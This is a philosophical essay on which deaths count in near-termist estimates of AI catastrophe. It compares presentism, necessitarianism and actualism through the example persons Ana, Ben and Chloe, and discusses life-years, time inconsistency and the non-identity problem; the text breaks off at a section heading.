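# Whose deaths count in near-termist arguments about AI risk: presentism, necessitarianism and actualism compared

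## The question: who counts among the dead in a future AI catastrophe

Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe that kills most or all of humanity, for example if people lose control of AI systems more capable than they are. Much of the best-known case for preventing such a catastrophe is longtermist, meaning that it appeals to the potentially enormous number of people who might otherwise live in future generations. A near-termist argument for the same work gives no weight to that possible population. It relies on benefits in the coming decades, above all the lives of people whom the catastrophe would kill. Estimating those benefits requires deciding whose lives to count. A catastrophe some years from now would also kill people born between now and then, and philosophers who work on population ethics (the ethics of choices that affect who exists and how many people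 there are) disagree about whether to count them.

The simplest near-termist calculation multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the number of people it would kill to get the expected number of deaths. If there is a 5% chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive, the expected toll is 400 million, and a policy that lowered the chance to 4% would save 80 million lives in expectation. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *How Important Is Population Ethics?* (2014) contains a calculation of this kind for nuclear war. Someone can either almost certainly save 100 million people from malaria or remove a 10% chance of a war that would kill everyone alive. With 7 billion people alive, the expected toll of the war is 700 million, so removing the risk is the better choice even for someone who cares only about present people. In a companion case, the threat is a bioterrorist attack with a 1% chance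 of killing everyone. The expected toll is then 70 million, so saving the malaria victims is the better choice on this calculation.

The longtermist argument yields a much larger estimate of the loss, but Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give two reasons for using a near-termist argument with democratic governments. First, many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Second, a government that accepted the premise would have grounds to impose extreme burdens on its present citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. Their own cost-benefit argument "assumes only that the present generation matters". *My most likely reason to die young is AI x-risk*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues more bluntly that AI safety is a pressing problem "for people alive today" and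 that talk of longtermism obscures this.

### Ana, Ben and Chloe

In the nuclear example, the war kills everyone alive now, so "people killed" has only one meaning. Estimates of AI risk usually cover a decade or more, during which some people die and others are born.

Suppose people are deciding today whether to act against a catastrophe that may kill everyone in 2040. Ana is alive today. Ben will be born in 2031, so the catastrophe would kill him at about age nine. Chloe would be born in 2045 if humanity avoided the catastrophe, and otherwise would never exist.

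Ana's death plainly belongs in the sum, with a small correction for the chance that she dies of something else before 2040. Shulman and Thornley make the same correction in their ten-year estimate, in which they expect 6.45% of living US citizens to die of other causes over the decade.

Ben is a harder case. Anyone counting the dead in 2040 would include him and see no reason to treat him differently from Ana. This practical rule of counting everyone alive when the catastrophe strikes is called "headcount at the date" below. But someone who multiplies the probability of catastrophe by today's population leaves out Ben and all the other interval births (people born after the decision and before the catastrophe), perhaps without noticing.

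Chloe is not killed, so no body count could include her. But she loses, if "loses" is the right word, a whole life that she would otherwise have had. For each of the three people, the question is therefore whether their loss should be counted, which is slightly broader than whether they die.

The usual distinctions have no clear place for Ben. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, distinguishes a perspective concerned with existing people from one that also includes all the possible future generations whose existence may depend on present choices. The narrower perspective covers Ana, and only the wider one covers Chloe. Ben does not exist yet, but if he is going to be born whatever anyone decides about AI, his existence does not depend on that choice. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post similarly contrasts the billions of people who currently exist with "merely possible" future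 persons, whose existence depends on what people do now, and Ben seems to be neither.

### Making people happy and making happy people

The standard reason for leaving Chloe out goes back to the philosopher Jan Narveson, who wrote in *Moral problems of population* (1973) that he was "in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". He had already argued for this view in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), replying to critics who held that utilitarianism, the theory that people should promote happiness, absurdly obliges everyone to have as many happy children as possible.

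Narveson replies that adding a happy person can raise average happiness without making anyone happier. If a couple in a population of N people with an average happiness of 1 has a child whose happiness is 2, the average rises to (N + 2)/(N + 1), slightly more than 1. Yet side effects aside, none of the original N people is happier, and neither is the child, who had no earlier level of happiness to rise from. Narveson compares the couple's reasoning to that of a king who tells the people of Fervia that their happiness is about to increase because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon be part of the country. The average goes up, but no existing Fervian gains anything, because the king has only changed which people he is averaging over.

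Parfit's *On Doing the Best for Our Children* describes Narveson's position as a claim about the form a utilitarian principle should take. An "impersonal" principle might be "We ought to increase happiness", while a "person-affecting" one might be "It is better to do what affects people for the better". On a person-affecting view, outcomes are better or worse only by being better or worse for particular people, so creating a happy person is not in itself an improvement. If humanity dies out in 2040, Chloe never exists, so extinction is not worse for her.

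The main rival is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, whoever has it and whether or not they would otherwise have existed. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023), in *Population Ethics*, calculate this total by multiplying the number of people by their average well-being, so 100 people at level 10 and 200 people at level 5 are equally good. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, explains that in cases like Chloe's, the total view implies that bringing someone into existence for 50 happy years is just as good as adding 50 happy years to the life of someone who already exists.

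On the total view, Chloe's loss counts in full, and so do the losses of her possible children and of everyone who might have come after them. Cold Takes' *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good* suggests that preventing extinction might be like saving 8 billion lives (the number of people alive today), 80 billion (counting the next ten generations) or 625 quadrillion (on one estimate of how many people could ever be born). The last figure is about 78 million times the first. Once it is included, what happens to Ana and Ben barely affects the total, and the argument has become a longtermist one. For someone who wants to avoid longtermism, much of the appeal of person-affecting views is that they give a principled reason to stop counting before Chloe, whereas simply ignoring the far future might look arbitrary. The choice of view also changes what to prioritise in the bioterrorism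 case above, where person-affecting views favour saving the 100 million malaria victims and the total view favours removing the 1% chance of extinction.

A near-termist need not hold a person-affecting view. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should do much more about catastrophic risk "even if future generations do not matter at all". A believer in the total view can accept this, since they claim only that the other reasons for action are sufficient. For such a believer, the deaths of Ana and Ben are a small part of the loss, and the near-termist sum is a lower bound on that loss, provided that the omitted lives would be worth living.

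"Near-termist" and "person-affecting" mean different things, although writers often use them interchangeably. *Ethics of existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, gives both as names for one argument. "Near-termist" concerns when the benefits arrive, and "person-affecting" concerns who can receive them. Lewis gives the example of planting a bomb with a 1,000-year timer, which some person-affecting views still count as a harm to the people the bomb will eventually kill. An argument against planting it on those grounds would be person-affecting but not near-termist.

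The slogan does not settle whether Ben counts. Once he exists, making him happy falls under "making people happy", and presumably so does not killing him at nine. But the decision at issue is made today, when Ben does not exist. Narveson's later wording is also ambiguous. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he says that what could justify interfering with people's choices about children is harm to actual persons, "alive, breathing, and acting now (or at any rate in their lifetimes)". Ben arguably counts under this wording, but only because of the parenthesis.

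### Three rules and their first verdicts

More exact versions of the person-affecting idea specify whose interests count. Greaves describes three in *Population axiology*, a survey of theories about when one population is better than another.

Presentism is the rule that only people alive at the time of the decision count. (It is unrelated to the view about time with the same name.) Necessitarianism is the rule that only people who exist under every option being considered count. Actualism is the rule that everyone who ever exists in the actual world counts, and merely possible people do not.

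| Rule | Ana (alive today) | Ben (born 2031) | Chloe (born 2045 if there is no catastrophe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentism | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| Necessitarianism | Counts | Counts (provisional) | Does not count |
| Actualism | Counts | Counts (provisional) | Does not count if the catastrophe happens |
| Total view, for comparison | Counts | Counts | Counts |

Presentism excludes Ben because he is not alive when people make the decision. Necessitarianism counts him because he is born nine years before the catastrophe and so exists whether or not anyone prevents it. It excludes Chloe, who exists only if someone prevents the catastrophe. She is a contingent person, meaning one who exists under some of the available options and not under others. Actualism counts Ben because he will exist. Its verdict on Chloe is odder because it depends on whether the catastrophe happens.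 Her interests count if humanity avoids it, but if everyone dies in 2040, she never exists and her loss does not count.

The two provisional verdicts on Ben need revising, because both rest on the doubtful assumption that the same child is born in 2031 whatever people decide about AI today. The Oxford Uehiro Centre post makes this point about climate policy, using a possible child called Linda, who exists only if a particular sperm from Leo meets a particular ovum from Lucia. A large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, and so which children are born. A policy that altered the course of AI could affect Ben's parents in the same way. Ben would then be a contingent person like Chloe, and necessitarianism would exclude him. On actualism, he would count only if people in fact chose the option under which he is born. Each of the three rules also faces its own objections, which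 are serious enough that Greaves judges all three rules "deeply implausible".

### What the rules leave open

After deciding whose deaths count, we still have to choose a unit of counting. Everyone dies eventually, so preventing a catastrophe postpones deaths, and it matters by how long. Lewis therefore counts life-years lost, the years that the victims would otherwise have lived, rather than deaths. He uses a population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died at once, each person would lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion life-years.

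The later an AI catastrophe happens, the less each person now alive stands to lose. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from a 40-year-old American with 40 years left to live, whose life US policymakers value at about $10 million. If the catastrophe happens in ten years, that person has only 30 years left to lose, so Jones scales the value down to $7.5 million.

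Counting life-years instead of deaths can make the treatment of Ben matter more. Suppose that Ana is 40 in 2026 and can expect to reach 80. A catastrophe in 2040 would cost her 26 years of life. Ben, who would be nine and have a life expectancy of 73, would lose 64 years, nearly two and a half times as many. A presentist who excludes Ben therefore leaves out a larger share of the loss than a count of deaths would suggest.

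The number of life-years lost also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Bostrom assumes the average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and about 1,400 if superintelligence arrives safely and medicine can then reverse ageing. On that assumption, Ana could lose many centuries of life in 2040, even though the rule about who counts hasn't changed. Some bad outcomes may hardly show up in either deaths or life-years. For example, people who lost all control over their future but lived to old age would add nothing to a death toll. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent human disempowerment, and argues that mortality alone cannot measure how severe an existential catastrophe is.

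The probability of catastrophe is a separate, empirical question. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several estimates. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", and Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25% probability that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. In a 2023 survey, 38% of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Not all of these estimates are probabilities that everyone dies, so they should not be used directly in the sum.

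Two people who put the risk at 1% and 20% will reach expected death tolls that differ twentyfold, even if they agree on whether Ben counts. Lewis observes that when estimates of the risk, or of how far money can reduce it, differ by a factor of ten or more, most of the disagreement about cost-effectiveness is empirical, and little comes from population ethics. But applying a counting rule also requires knowing when the catastrophe would happen. If it happened in 2060 rather than 2030, a much larger share of the victims would be in Ben's position, because many of the people now alive will have died of other causes by then. The same 10% risk can therefore give different counts for the two dates.

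## Presentism: counting only people alive now

Presentism, as Greaves defines it, holds that people who "might or will exist in the future" do not matter. It is the most restrictive of the three rules. Anyone alive at the time of a decision is an actual person and will have existed whatever people choose, so necessitarians and actualists count everyone presentists count, and may count others as well.

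A presentist making a decision in 2026 lists everyone alive in 2026 and, for each possible outcome, adds up the lifetime well-being of the people on the list, ignoring everybody else. (Adding is Greaves's simplifying assumption. A presentist could also give extra weight to the badly off.) The list depends on the date of the decision, not the date of the harm, so Ana stays on it whether the catastrophe comes in 2040 or 2060. Presentism therefore differs from a discount on later events. Earl (2011) illustrates this in *Ontology and the Paradox of Future Generations* with his daughter, who was five when he wrote and will be 85 in 2091. He thinks he already has obligations that concern her life at that age, such as not wasting natural resources. A granddaughter who is not yet born may be alive in the same year and suffer from the same waste, but Earl concludes that he has no obligations to her.

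Greaves finds hardly any serious defenders of presentism, and cites only some presentist-sounding remarks in a 1988 article by David Heyd, who elsewhere in the article gives the same ideas a more necessitarian form. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, reads Heyd the same way. He also describes a view of Frances Kamm's as "largely presentist", finds Kieran Setiya presentist in some places and actualist in others, and finds presentism, necessitarianism and actualism at different points in an article by John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter.

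Earl argues more explicitly than most, but for a weaker claim. He starts from three statements that cannot all be true: we have duties to future generations, future generations do not exist, and nobody can have a duty to something that does not exist. He rejects the first. But he keeps what he calls non-directed obligations, which we owe to nobody in particular, such as the obligation not to pollute. Earl can therefore agree that there is a strong reason to prevent Ben's death in 2040, but not that we owe it to Ben. A presentist about death tolls must go further and hold that Ben's death adds nothing to the reasons for acting.

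### Four reasons for the rule

Presentism is attractive partly because it is the literal reading of near-termists' appeals to "people alive today". But near-termists may only mean to contrast these people with those in the far future. tlevin (2022), in *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, describes a student who said he cared about "kids going hungry today", not hypothetical future people. tlevin offered him a version of this case. An education official spends a year designing a better kindergarten curriculum, which reaches classrooms six years later. Most of the children who benefit are five, so they did not exist when she did the work. If only people alive at the time counted, she should have written a second-grade curriculum instead. The student seemed "pretty convinced", which suggests that he had never meant to exclude children born in the next few years. One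 conversation is thin evidence, but Lukas Gloor, commenting on the post, also doubts that presentism is a common alternative to longtermism.

A better reason is that presentism tracks self-interest. Ana has a selfish reason to want the 2040 catastrophe prevented, and so does everyone else on the 2026 list who expects to be alive then. The rule also suits democratic politics. With a voting age of 18, nobody born after 2026 will vote before 2044, so presentists count every voter a government faces before the catastrophe. A presentist calculation can therefore persuade a government, as Shulman and Thornley intend theirs to do.

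However, whose deaths matter is a separate question from what will persuade voters. Someone who excluded Ben because he has no vote would also have to exclude today's nine-year-olds, who will be 23 in 2040, and a national government would have to exclude foreigners. Presentists count both groups. So the appeal to voters is a reason to show them a presentist sum, but not to treat that sum as complete.

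The rule also has a moral motive. In *Week 3*, lecture notes on person-affecting theories, Greaves traces presentism to an "agent-relative" morality, in which what people ought to do depends on their relation to those affected, much as parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. On this view, one's "moral club" consists of one's contemporaries. But Ben will be Ana's contemporary for nine years, including when he dies, so restricting the club to people who are already contemporaries on the day of the decision needs further argument. Even Martin Golding, who limits moral concern to members of a community with a shared social ideal, draws the line after "immediate posterity", which would presumably include Ben (Golding's view is summarised in Grey (1996), *Possible Persons and the Problems of Posterity*).

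Presentism seems to need no theory of possible people, because a presentist only has to know who is alive now. A necessitarian has to work out who would exist under each option, and an actualist must predict which option people will in fact choose. Needing less information is an advantage, and it spares the presentist some structural problems that Greaves finds in the other two rules.

But counting only people alive now omits Ben, who will be nine in 2040, and a presentist needs to explain why existing then isn't enough. Earl argues that a duty requires its object to exist at present. He considers the alternative that the object must exist either now or later, and replies that insisting on this begs the question. The same objection seems to apply to his own principle, since the dispute is about whether people can have duties to those who will exist later.

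Philosophers who think in terms of rights have at least two answers to Earl, and both give Ben some weight, whereas presentism gives him none. Floris (2026) discusses both in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*. The common answer is that people acquire rights when they come to exist, and an earlier act can violate those rights later. So a reckless decision in 2026 could violate Ben's rights in 2040. Floris rejects this answer because it makes whether an act is wrong depend on how things turn out. He argues that people who are sufficiently likely to exist in the future already have moral status as "expected persons", though their rights are less stringent than those of people now alive. He compares them with the dead, whose wishes we can respect for their sake although they no longer exist. Floris is writing about the distant future, but his argument should apply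 at least as well to a child due in five years.

### Bliss, hell and a delayed bomb

Greaves's main objection to presentism is a case she calls "future bliss or hell". Two possible futures have equally large populations, and nobody in either population is alive yet. Everyone's life is blissful in one future and hellish in the other. Since presentists give no weight to these people, they must judge the two futures equally good, which Greaves calls "obviously absurd".

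A presentist might amend the rule so that future suffering counts but future happiness does not. The amended rule favours bliss over hell. But if we replace the hellish lives with mediocre ones that are still worth living, as Greaves does in a companion case aimed at actualism, the amended presentist is again indifferent between the two options. The amendment also does little to make Ben's death count. If his nine years are happy, his life contains no great suffering, and he loses future happiness by dying, which the amended rule ignores.

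Another reply to Greaves is that the blissful and hellish futures in her case contain different people, so choosing hell makes no particular person worse off. Someone with person-affecting sympathies may think this explains away the absurdity. The reply does not work for Lewis's bomb with the 1,000-year timer. Suppose that planting the bomb in a remote place does not affect who is born. Its victims would then have existed anyway, and would have been better off without the bomb. A presentist still has to say that their deaths are no reason against planting it.

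The timer does not need to be so long. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit says in passing that he would be to blame if he left a man-trap on his land "which ten years later maims a five-year-old child". Ben's situation is very similar, except that the decision comes 14 years before the harm, he is nine, and he dies rather than being maimed. Yet presentists give his death no weight in a decision made today.

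tlevin adds a twist to a case of this kind. A hiker drops a glass bottle and leaves the shards where they are. Ten years later, he returns and sees a child cut herself on them. He feels guilty until he thinks to ask how old she is. She is eight, so she did not exist when he dropped the bottle, and he is relieved to find that he did nothing wrong.

A presentist could object that traps and broken glass are harms people inflict, whereas the argument about AI risk is often about preventing harm. Perhaps the duty to help doesn't extend to the unborn, even if the duty not to injure does. But tlevin also gives an example about helping, in which an architect takes a worse-paid job designing sea walls for Bangladesh. In 2042, 20 years after her decision, the walls save thousands of lives in a typhoon, and her share of the credit comes to dozens of lives. She could instead have taken a better-paid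 job and donated enough to save dozens of people from malaria. To compare the two careers, a presentist has to ask how many of the people saved by the walls were over 20. AI safety work is similar, since people work now to protect a population of mixed ages later.

In a comment on the post, Michael Plant called these cases "objectionably uncharitable" because tlevin did not set out the strongest person-affecting view or say how its defenders would respond. tlevin answered that the post was aimed at an opinion people actually express, and accepted that person-affecting views other than presentism escape the cases. This seems right. The examples are a good argument against presentism but a poor one for the total view, since someone can care about the child and the shards without thinking that anyone should create more children. The remaining option for a presentist is to accept the results,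 which is consistent but gives nobody else a reason to ignore Ben. According to tlevin, the writer Émile Torres did this with a version of the sea-wall case, shrugging it off on the grounds that utilitarians shrug at the unwelcome implications of their own theory.

### Why the same plan looks different later

Ben will be born in 2031, so a presentist gives him no weight in 2026 but counts him as much as Ana in any decision from 2031 on. Suppose a safety measure would save him in 2040 but leave people alive in 2026 slightly worse off. The presentist rejects the measure in 2026 but accepts it in 2031 if it is still available. Her decision changes even though she has learned nothing new, since she already knew in 2026 that children would be born.

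This kind of reversal is called time inconsistency, and it can leave a presentist worse off by her own standards. Suppose she must choose in 2026 between two shelters, each of which would protect its occupants from a disaster in 2040. The north shelter would save 100 people, all alive in 2026. The south shelter would save 150 people, of whom 60 are alive in 2026 and 90 will be born by 2035. For simplicity, assume none of them dies before 2040.

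In 2026 she compares 100 with 60 and chooses the north shelter. In 2035 she compares 100 with 150 and prefers the south one. If she can switch for a small enough fee, she pays it, though she could have had the south shelter without the fee by choosing it at the start. That would have been better than switching later by both her 2026 count and her 2035 count, since the same people survive and she pays nothing extra. If she cannot switch, she faces the disaster with a shelter she now thinks is the wrong one.

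Whether she also condemns her earlier choice depends on which list she uses to judge it. If she uses the list from the date of the decision, she thinks she chose correctly in 2026, like the relieved hiker, even while she tries to undo what she did. If she uses the current list, she thinks she chose wrongly, and she could have predicted in 2026 that she would think so. In both cases, her preference about what should happen in 2040 has reversed.

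Grey thinks that many puzzles about posterity arise from a shift of this kind in the group of people whom an act can benefit or harm. Ordinary moral thinking mostly concerns contemporaries, over periods too short for the group to change much, so people rarely have to say which date they are using to decide who counts. The date matters more in longer plans. For example, when a student begins a six-year medical course in order to treat newborn babies, none of the babies she will treat is alive yet, so presentism does not count them at that point.

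A presentist might reply that she can bind her later self. She could sign a contract in 2026 that rules out switching shelters, or resolve to stick to the plan. Either method avoids the fee. But in 2035 she would be letting 150 living people die to save 100, because 90 of the 150 were not alive in 2026. By then presentism requires her to count all 150. If she keeps to the plan anyway, she has replaced presentism with a rule that only people alive in 2026 count, and it is hard to see what is special about 2026. A government also has the problem that its successors may not honour the commitment.

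She could instead anticipate the reversal and choose the south shelter immediately, to save the fee. This gives the right answer in the example, but only because she can still switch in 2035. If the decision is irreversible, she has no later choice to anticipate, so she builds the north shelter. Ben can't influence her decision because he starts to count only after she has made it. The same goes for any AI safety measure that works only if people adopt it before 2031.

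A better defence is that foreseeable changes of this sort are a normal part of life. *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, a review of the economist's book, explains that he thinks potential parents give less weight to children they could have than to themselves and their existing children, while knowing that they will want to share equally with any child they do have. Such parents don't seem irrational. But the lower weight mainly affects the decision whether to have the child. Couples who expect to have one often start saving before conception, which would make no sense if the child's interests counted for nothing until later.

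### A group that shrinks and ages

Presentism also affects how much its adherents will pay for safety at different dates. A presentist in 2026 counts only people alive in 2026, and that group ages and shrinks over time. Lewis points out that this makes it less attractive to a presentist to spend the same money on the same reduction in risk ten years later.

A simplified population shows the two effects separately. Suppose that 8 billion people are spread evenly across all ages from 0 to 80, that everyone dies at exactly 80, and that births replace deaths. If a catastrophe kills everyone today, the victims lose 40 years each on average, or 320 billion life-years in total. If it happens in 20 years, it still kills 8 billion people who lose an average of 40 years each, but only 6 billion of them are alive today. Those 6 billion will be between 20 and 80 by then, so they lose 30 years each on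 average, or 180 billion life-years in total. The delay therefore reduces the toll a presentist counts by a quarter if measured in deaths and by 44% if measured in life-years.

Lewis concludes that presentists have a fairly short time horizon and should care most about risks in the near future. If the risk is low now and will rise later in the century, this further reduces what safety work is worth to them. (Partly to avoid such complications, he designed his own cost estimate around a single year's spending.)

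But the reduction applies only when people look ahead. A presentist in 2046 will count everyone alive then, 8 billion people with an average of 40 years left, so safety spending will look as valuable to her as it does to a presentist today. Suppose the presentists running a foundation in 2026 are deciding whether to save money for safety work in 2046. They will judge the later work a poor use of money, and their successors will wish they had saved more.

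### Counting Ben through other people's wishes

Perhaps a presentist can count Ben indirectly. Suppose he will be Ana's grandson. Ana is alive now, and she hopes for grandchildren who live long lives. If her well-being depends partly on whether her wishes come true, a catastrophe is worse for her if it kills Ben at nine. This argument covers many children, since nearly every child born before 2040 will have parents who are alive today.

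Several philosophers have tried to base concern for posterity on the attachments of living people. John Passmore, in Grey's account, bases it on a chain of love, in which we care about our grandchildren, who will care about theirs, and so on. Samuel Scheffler, whose book Greaves reviews, offers what he calls reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. The reasons of interest arise because the value of many things people do now depends on humanity surviving long after they are gone. Medical research and building institutions are plausible examples.

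These are good reasons for living people to care about the future, but they are a poor substitute for counting Ben. In most disasters, a child's death harms the people who grieve for him, but if a catastrophe kills everyone at about the same time, there is hardly any grief. Ana's wish that Ben should grow old still goes unfulfilled, but philosophers disagree about whether that is bad for her if she never finds out. On a hedonist theory, which measures well-being by how people's lives feel, it is not. So the indirect argument may fail in the case of human extinction, unless the presentist adopts a theory of well-being on which satisfying desires matters in itself.

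Even on such a theory, Ben's indirect weight depends on how much other people want him to live. A child nobody hopes for would count less than Ben, even though both would lose the same number of years. Moreover, Ana wants Ben to survive because she thinks his death would be terrible for him, not merely so that her own wish comes true. A presentist who relies on her concern is giving weight to Ben only because Ana rejects the presentist's view that he has no weight of his own.

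The indirect argument may also count too many people. Passmore's chain of concern has no obvious end, although Grey notes that it provides no obligations to future societies we would find unlovable. Scheffler's reasons of interest concern the survival of humanity, which requires people like Chloe to be born. A near-termist who chose presentism to count only people alive today would therefore end up giving some value to later generations. The wishes of the living do belong in a study of what voters would pay to reduce AI risk, because voters who want their future children to be safe will presumably pay more. But these wishes would remove the time inconsistency only if people now cared about Ben exactly as much as presentists will have to in 2031.

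### People already conceived

A presentist also has to decide when a person starts to count. With roughly 130 million births a year, about 100 million of the fetuses in the womb at any moment will later be born, which is a little over 1% of the number of people alive. Including them would make little difference to the death toll of a catastrophe that kills everyone. But the choice is awkward in principle, because it determines whether a fetus counts fully or not at all.

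Parfit compares two medical programmes. In one, doctors test pregnant women and treat a condition that would otherwise handicap the child. In the other, doctors test women who plan to conceive and advise those with a temporary condition to wait two months, so that they have a different child without the handicap. Each programme would result in 1,000 more children a year being born without the handicap. Parfit stipulates that neither can start for a year, so none of the children has been conceived when the decision is made, and he considers the programmes equally worthwhile. A presentist has to say that neither benefits any child who counts. If the pregnancy tests could start this week, a presentist who counts fetuses would see a benefit to the children already in the womb, but one who counts people only from birth still would not.

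If people count only from birth, injuring a fetus a week before delivery therefore harms no one who counts, even if the child lives with the effects for 80 years. Counting from conception avoids this, but it gives an embryo the same place on the list as Ana, which many people would reject because of what it seems to imply about abortion. Earl discusses month-old fetuses as beings that exist now but are only potentially persons, so his requirement that the object of a duty must exist does not rule out duties to them. But he doubts that a potential person has the rights of an actual one, just as being potentially 70 does not entitle a man under 40 to a pensioner's discount.

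The presentist could instead include a fetus only if it will be born. This fits a common combination of beliefs, which Grey defends as consistent, that the unborn have no right to life but that future people have a right to decent conditions. It also explains why injuring a fetus matters when a child will live with the injury. But it makes the fetus's place on the list depend on a future birth, and that condition would also include Ben, who will be born.

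## Necessitarianism: counting people who will exist whatever is chosen

A necessitarian counts Ben because he is going to be born anyway, a reason a presentist could not accept. She counts only the people who would exist under every option open to whoever is deciding. Greaves defines the rule for two options, A and B, as counting the people who exist in both. The date of birth makes no difference in itself, so a child due in 2131 could count too.

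Peter Singer calls this the "prior existence" view and discusses it in connection with eating meat. The Victorian essayist Leslie Stephen argued that the pig has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon, since without that demand there would be no pigs. Singer (2011) explains in *Taking Life* that someone who holds the total view must take this argument seriously, because a pleasant life for a future pig is a reason to breed it. On the prior existence view it is not a reason, because the pig's existence depends on the decision. Singer adds that beings who do not exist yet also count if they "will exist, irrespective of what we now decide".

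Greaves describes Singer as sympathetic to the view rather than committed to it. In *The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2014) suggest that even people who find the prior existence view more plausible than the total view should allow for being wrong, perhaps by giving a possible future life 10% of the value of a present one. The 625 quadrillion people who might ever be born would then count as much as 62.5 quadrillion present people, so a near-termist who hedges this way ends up with a longtermist argument.

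Heyd (1992) advocates the rule outright in *Genethics*, but he calls people "actual" if their existence does not depend on human choice and "potential" if it does. Heyd's "actual" people are what necessitarians call necessary people, and actualists use the word differently. They include the 120 million Mexicans whom American policymakers could expect to be living in the twenty-first century. They also include babies not yet conceived, for whose sake an obstetrician has a duty to keep up to date with medicine. A child that a couple is thinking of conceiving is only potential, and Heyd gives such a child no moral standing.

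Heyd accepts that the same person can count for one decision-maker and not for another. He imagines two couples on a desert island, each considering whether to have a child and neither able or entitled to interfere in the other's choice. Each couple has to take the other's future child as given and consider its interests, but the child's own parents do not. Similarly, an AI company cannot decide whether Ben's parents have a child, so Ben would count in the company's decisions in 2026 even though he does not yet count in his parents'.

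### The appeal of counting Ben but not Chloe

Near-termists seem to want to count Ana and Ben but not Chloe. This gives the same result as a headcount at the date, and there is a reason to stop there, since everyone counted is someone whose life can go better or worse.

Necessitarianism also seems to avoid the worst results of presentism. A necessitarian in 2026 already counts the 90 unborn people the south shelter would save, so she chooses it at once and has no reason to switch in 2035. She can also object to a man-trap that maims a child born after someone set it.

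Parfit describes a case in which a technician is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later, a leak kills and injures thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank. On that assumption, a necessitarian counts every victim, and a presentist counts none. An engineer who skips a safety test on an AI system in 2026 may seem to be in the technician's position.

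Real safety measures change probabilities, which slightly complicates the definition. Suppose a measure lowers the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 4%. In 95 cases out of 100, there is no catastrophe with or without the measure, so Chloe is born either way and the measure does nothing for her. In the one case in 100 where it prevents the catastrophe, she exists only because of it, so a necessitarian who goes through the cases one at a time still does not count her. Other ways of handling risk are possible, and Thornley (2023), in *Papers in Population Ethics*, considers it an open question how person-affecting views should handle it.

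All of this assumes that the same Ben is born under every option, and there is a good argument that he is not.

### How a safety grant changes who is born

Like Linda in the climate example, Ben exists only if one particular sperm meets one particular egg. If his mother conceived a month later, she would have a different child. Some philosophers think a person could have grown from different cells if the child and its life were similar enough. Parfit points out that even they would admit a child conceived in another month would not in fact have been the same person.

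He uses this to raise a difficulty about a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child now, a boy, and gives him a poor start in life. If she waits, this boy will never exist, and she will have a different child instead. So, provided that his life is worth living, her decision is not worse for him, and the natural objection that waiting would be better for her child does not apply to him. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Many choices that look bad for future people are not worse for any of them, because those people would not otherwise have existed.

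Parfit gives a public policy version of the technician case, in which a community chooses between two energy policies, one of which is risky in the long run but raises living standards for two centuries. The community takes the risk, and a similar catastrophe kills thousands. But people marry different partners and conceive at different times depending on the policy, so the victims would not have existed under the other one. The risky policy was therefore not worse for them, yet Parfit thinks the objection to it is just as strong as if it had been worse for them. A necessitarian cannot count these victims, since they exist under only one of the options.

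MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, give reasons to think that an act as seemingly minor as an AI safety grant could change which people will exist. They build on James Lenman (2000), who argues that the unforeseeable consequences of our actions leave us clueless about their overall value, and on Greaves (2016), who considers the effects of altering local traffic. In their own example, someone driving to the supermarket slightly delays or speeds up many other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, and a shift of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg.

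Now suppose a foundation funds a safety researcher in 2026, and she drives to her new office every morning. If 130 million children are born each year to a world population of 8 billion, there is one birth for about every 22,000 days that people live through. A commute that slightly alters the day of 1,000 people will therefore probably not change any conception that day. But if their later days also run a little differently, we should expect the first changed conception within about three weeks. (MacAskill and Mogensen put the threshold at 700,000 altered days, which seems far too cautious.)

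The effects then multiply. The new child wakes her parents at different times, delays different people and later has children of her own. Her siblings may be different people too. *How fragile was history?*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the spread to people outside the family "horizontal contagion", since anyone whose routine the child disturbs may conceive at a slightly different moment.

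The effects of a law or an international pause on AI development could spread faster. Parfit notes that during the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early, which affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. News of a pause would reach hundreds of millions of people on the same day, and some of them would stay up to read about it. Over the following years, the pause would also change where people worked and whom they met. Choosing a launch date for an AI system would have similar effects.

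If this is right, Parfit was probably wrong to assume that the technician's choice leaves the later population unchanged. A technician who checks the tank gets home later, and the effects of that delay on who is born have two centuries to spread. The same goes for Lewis's bomb with the 1,000-year timer. A necessitarian could object to planting it only if its victims would have existed whether or not it was planted, which is very hard to believe over 1,000 years.

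### How quickly interval births drop out

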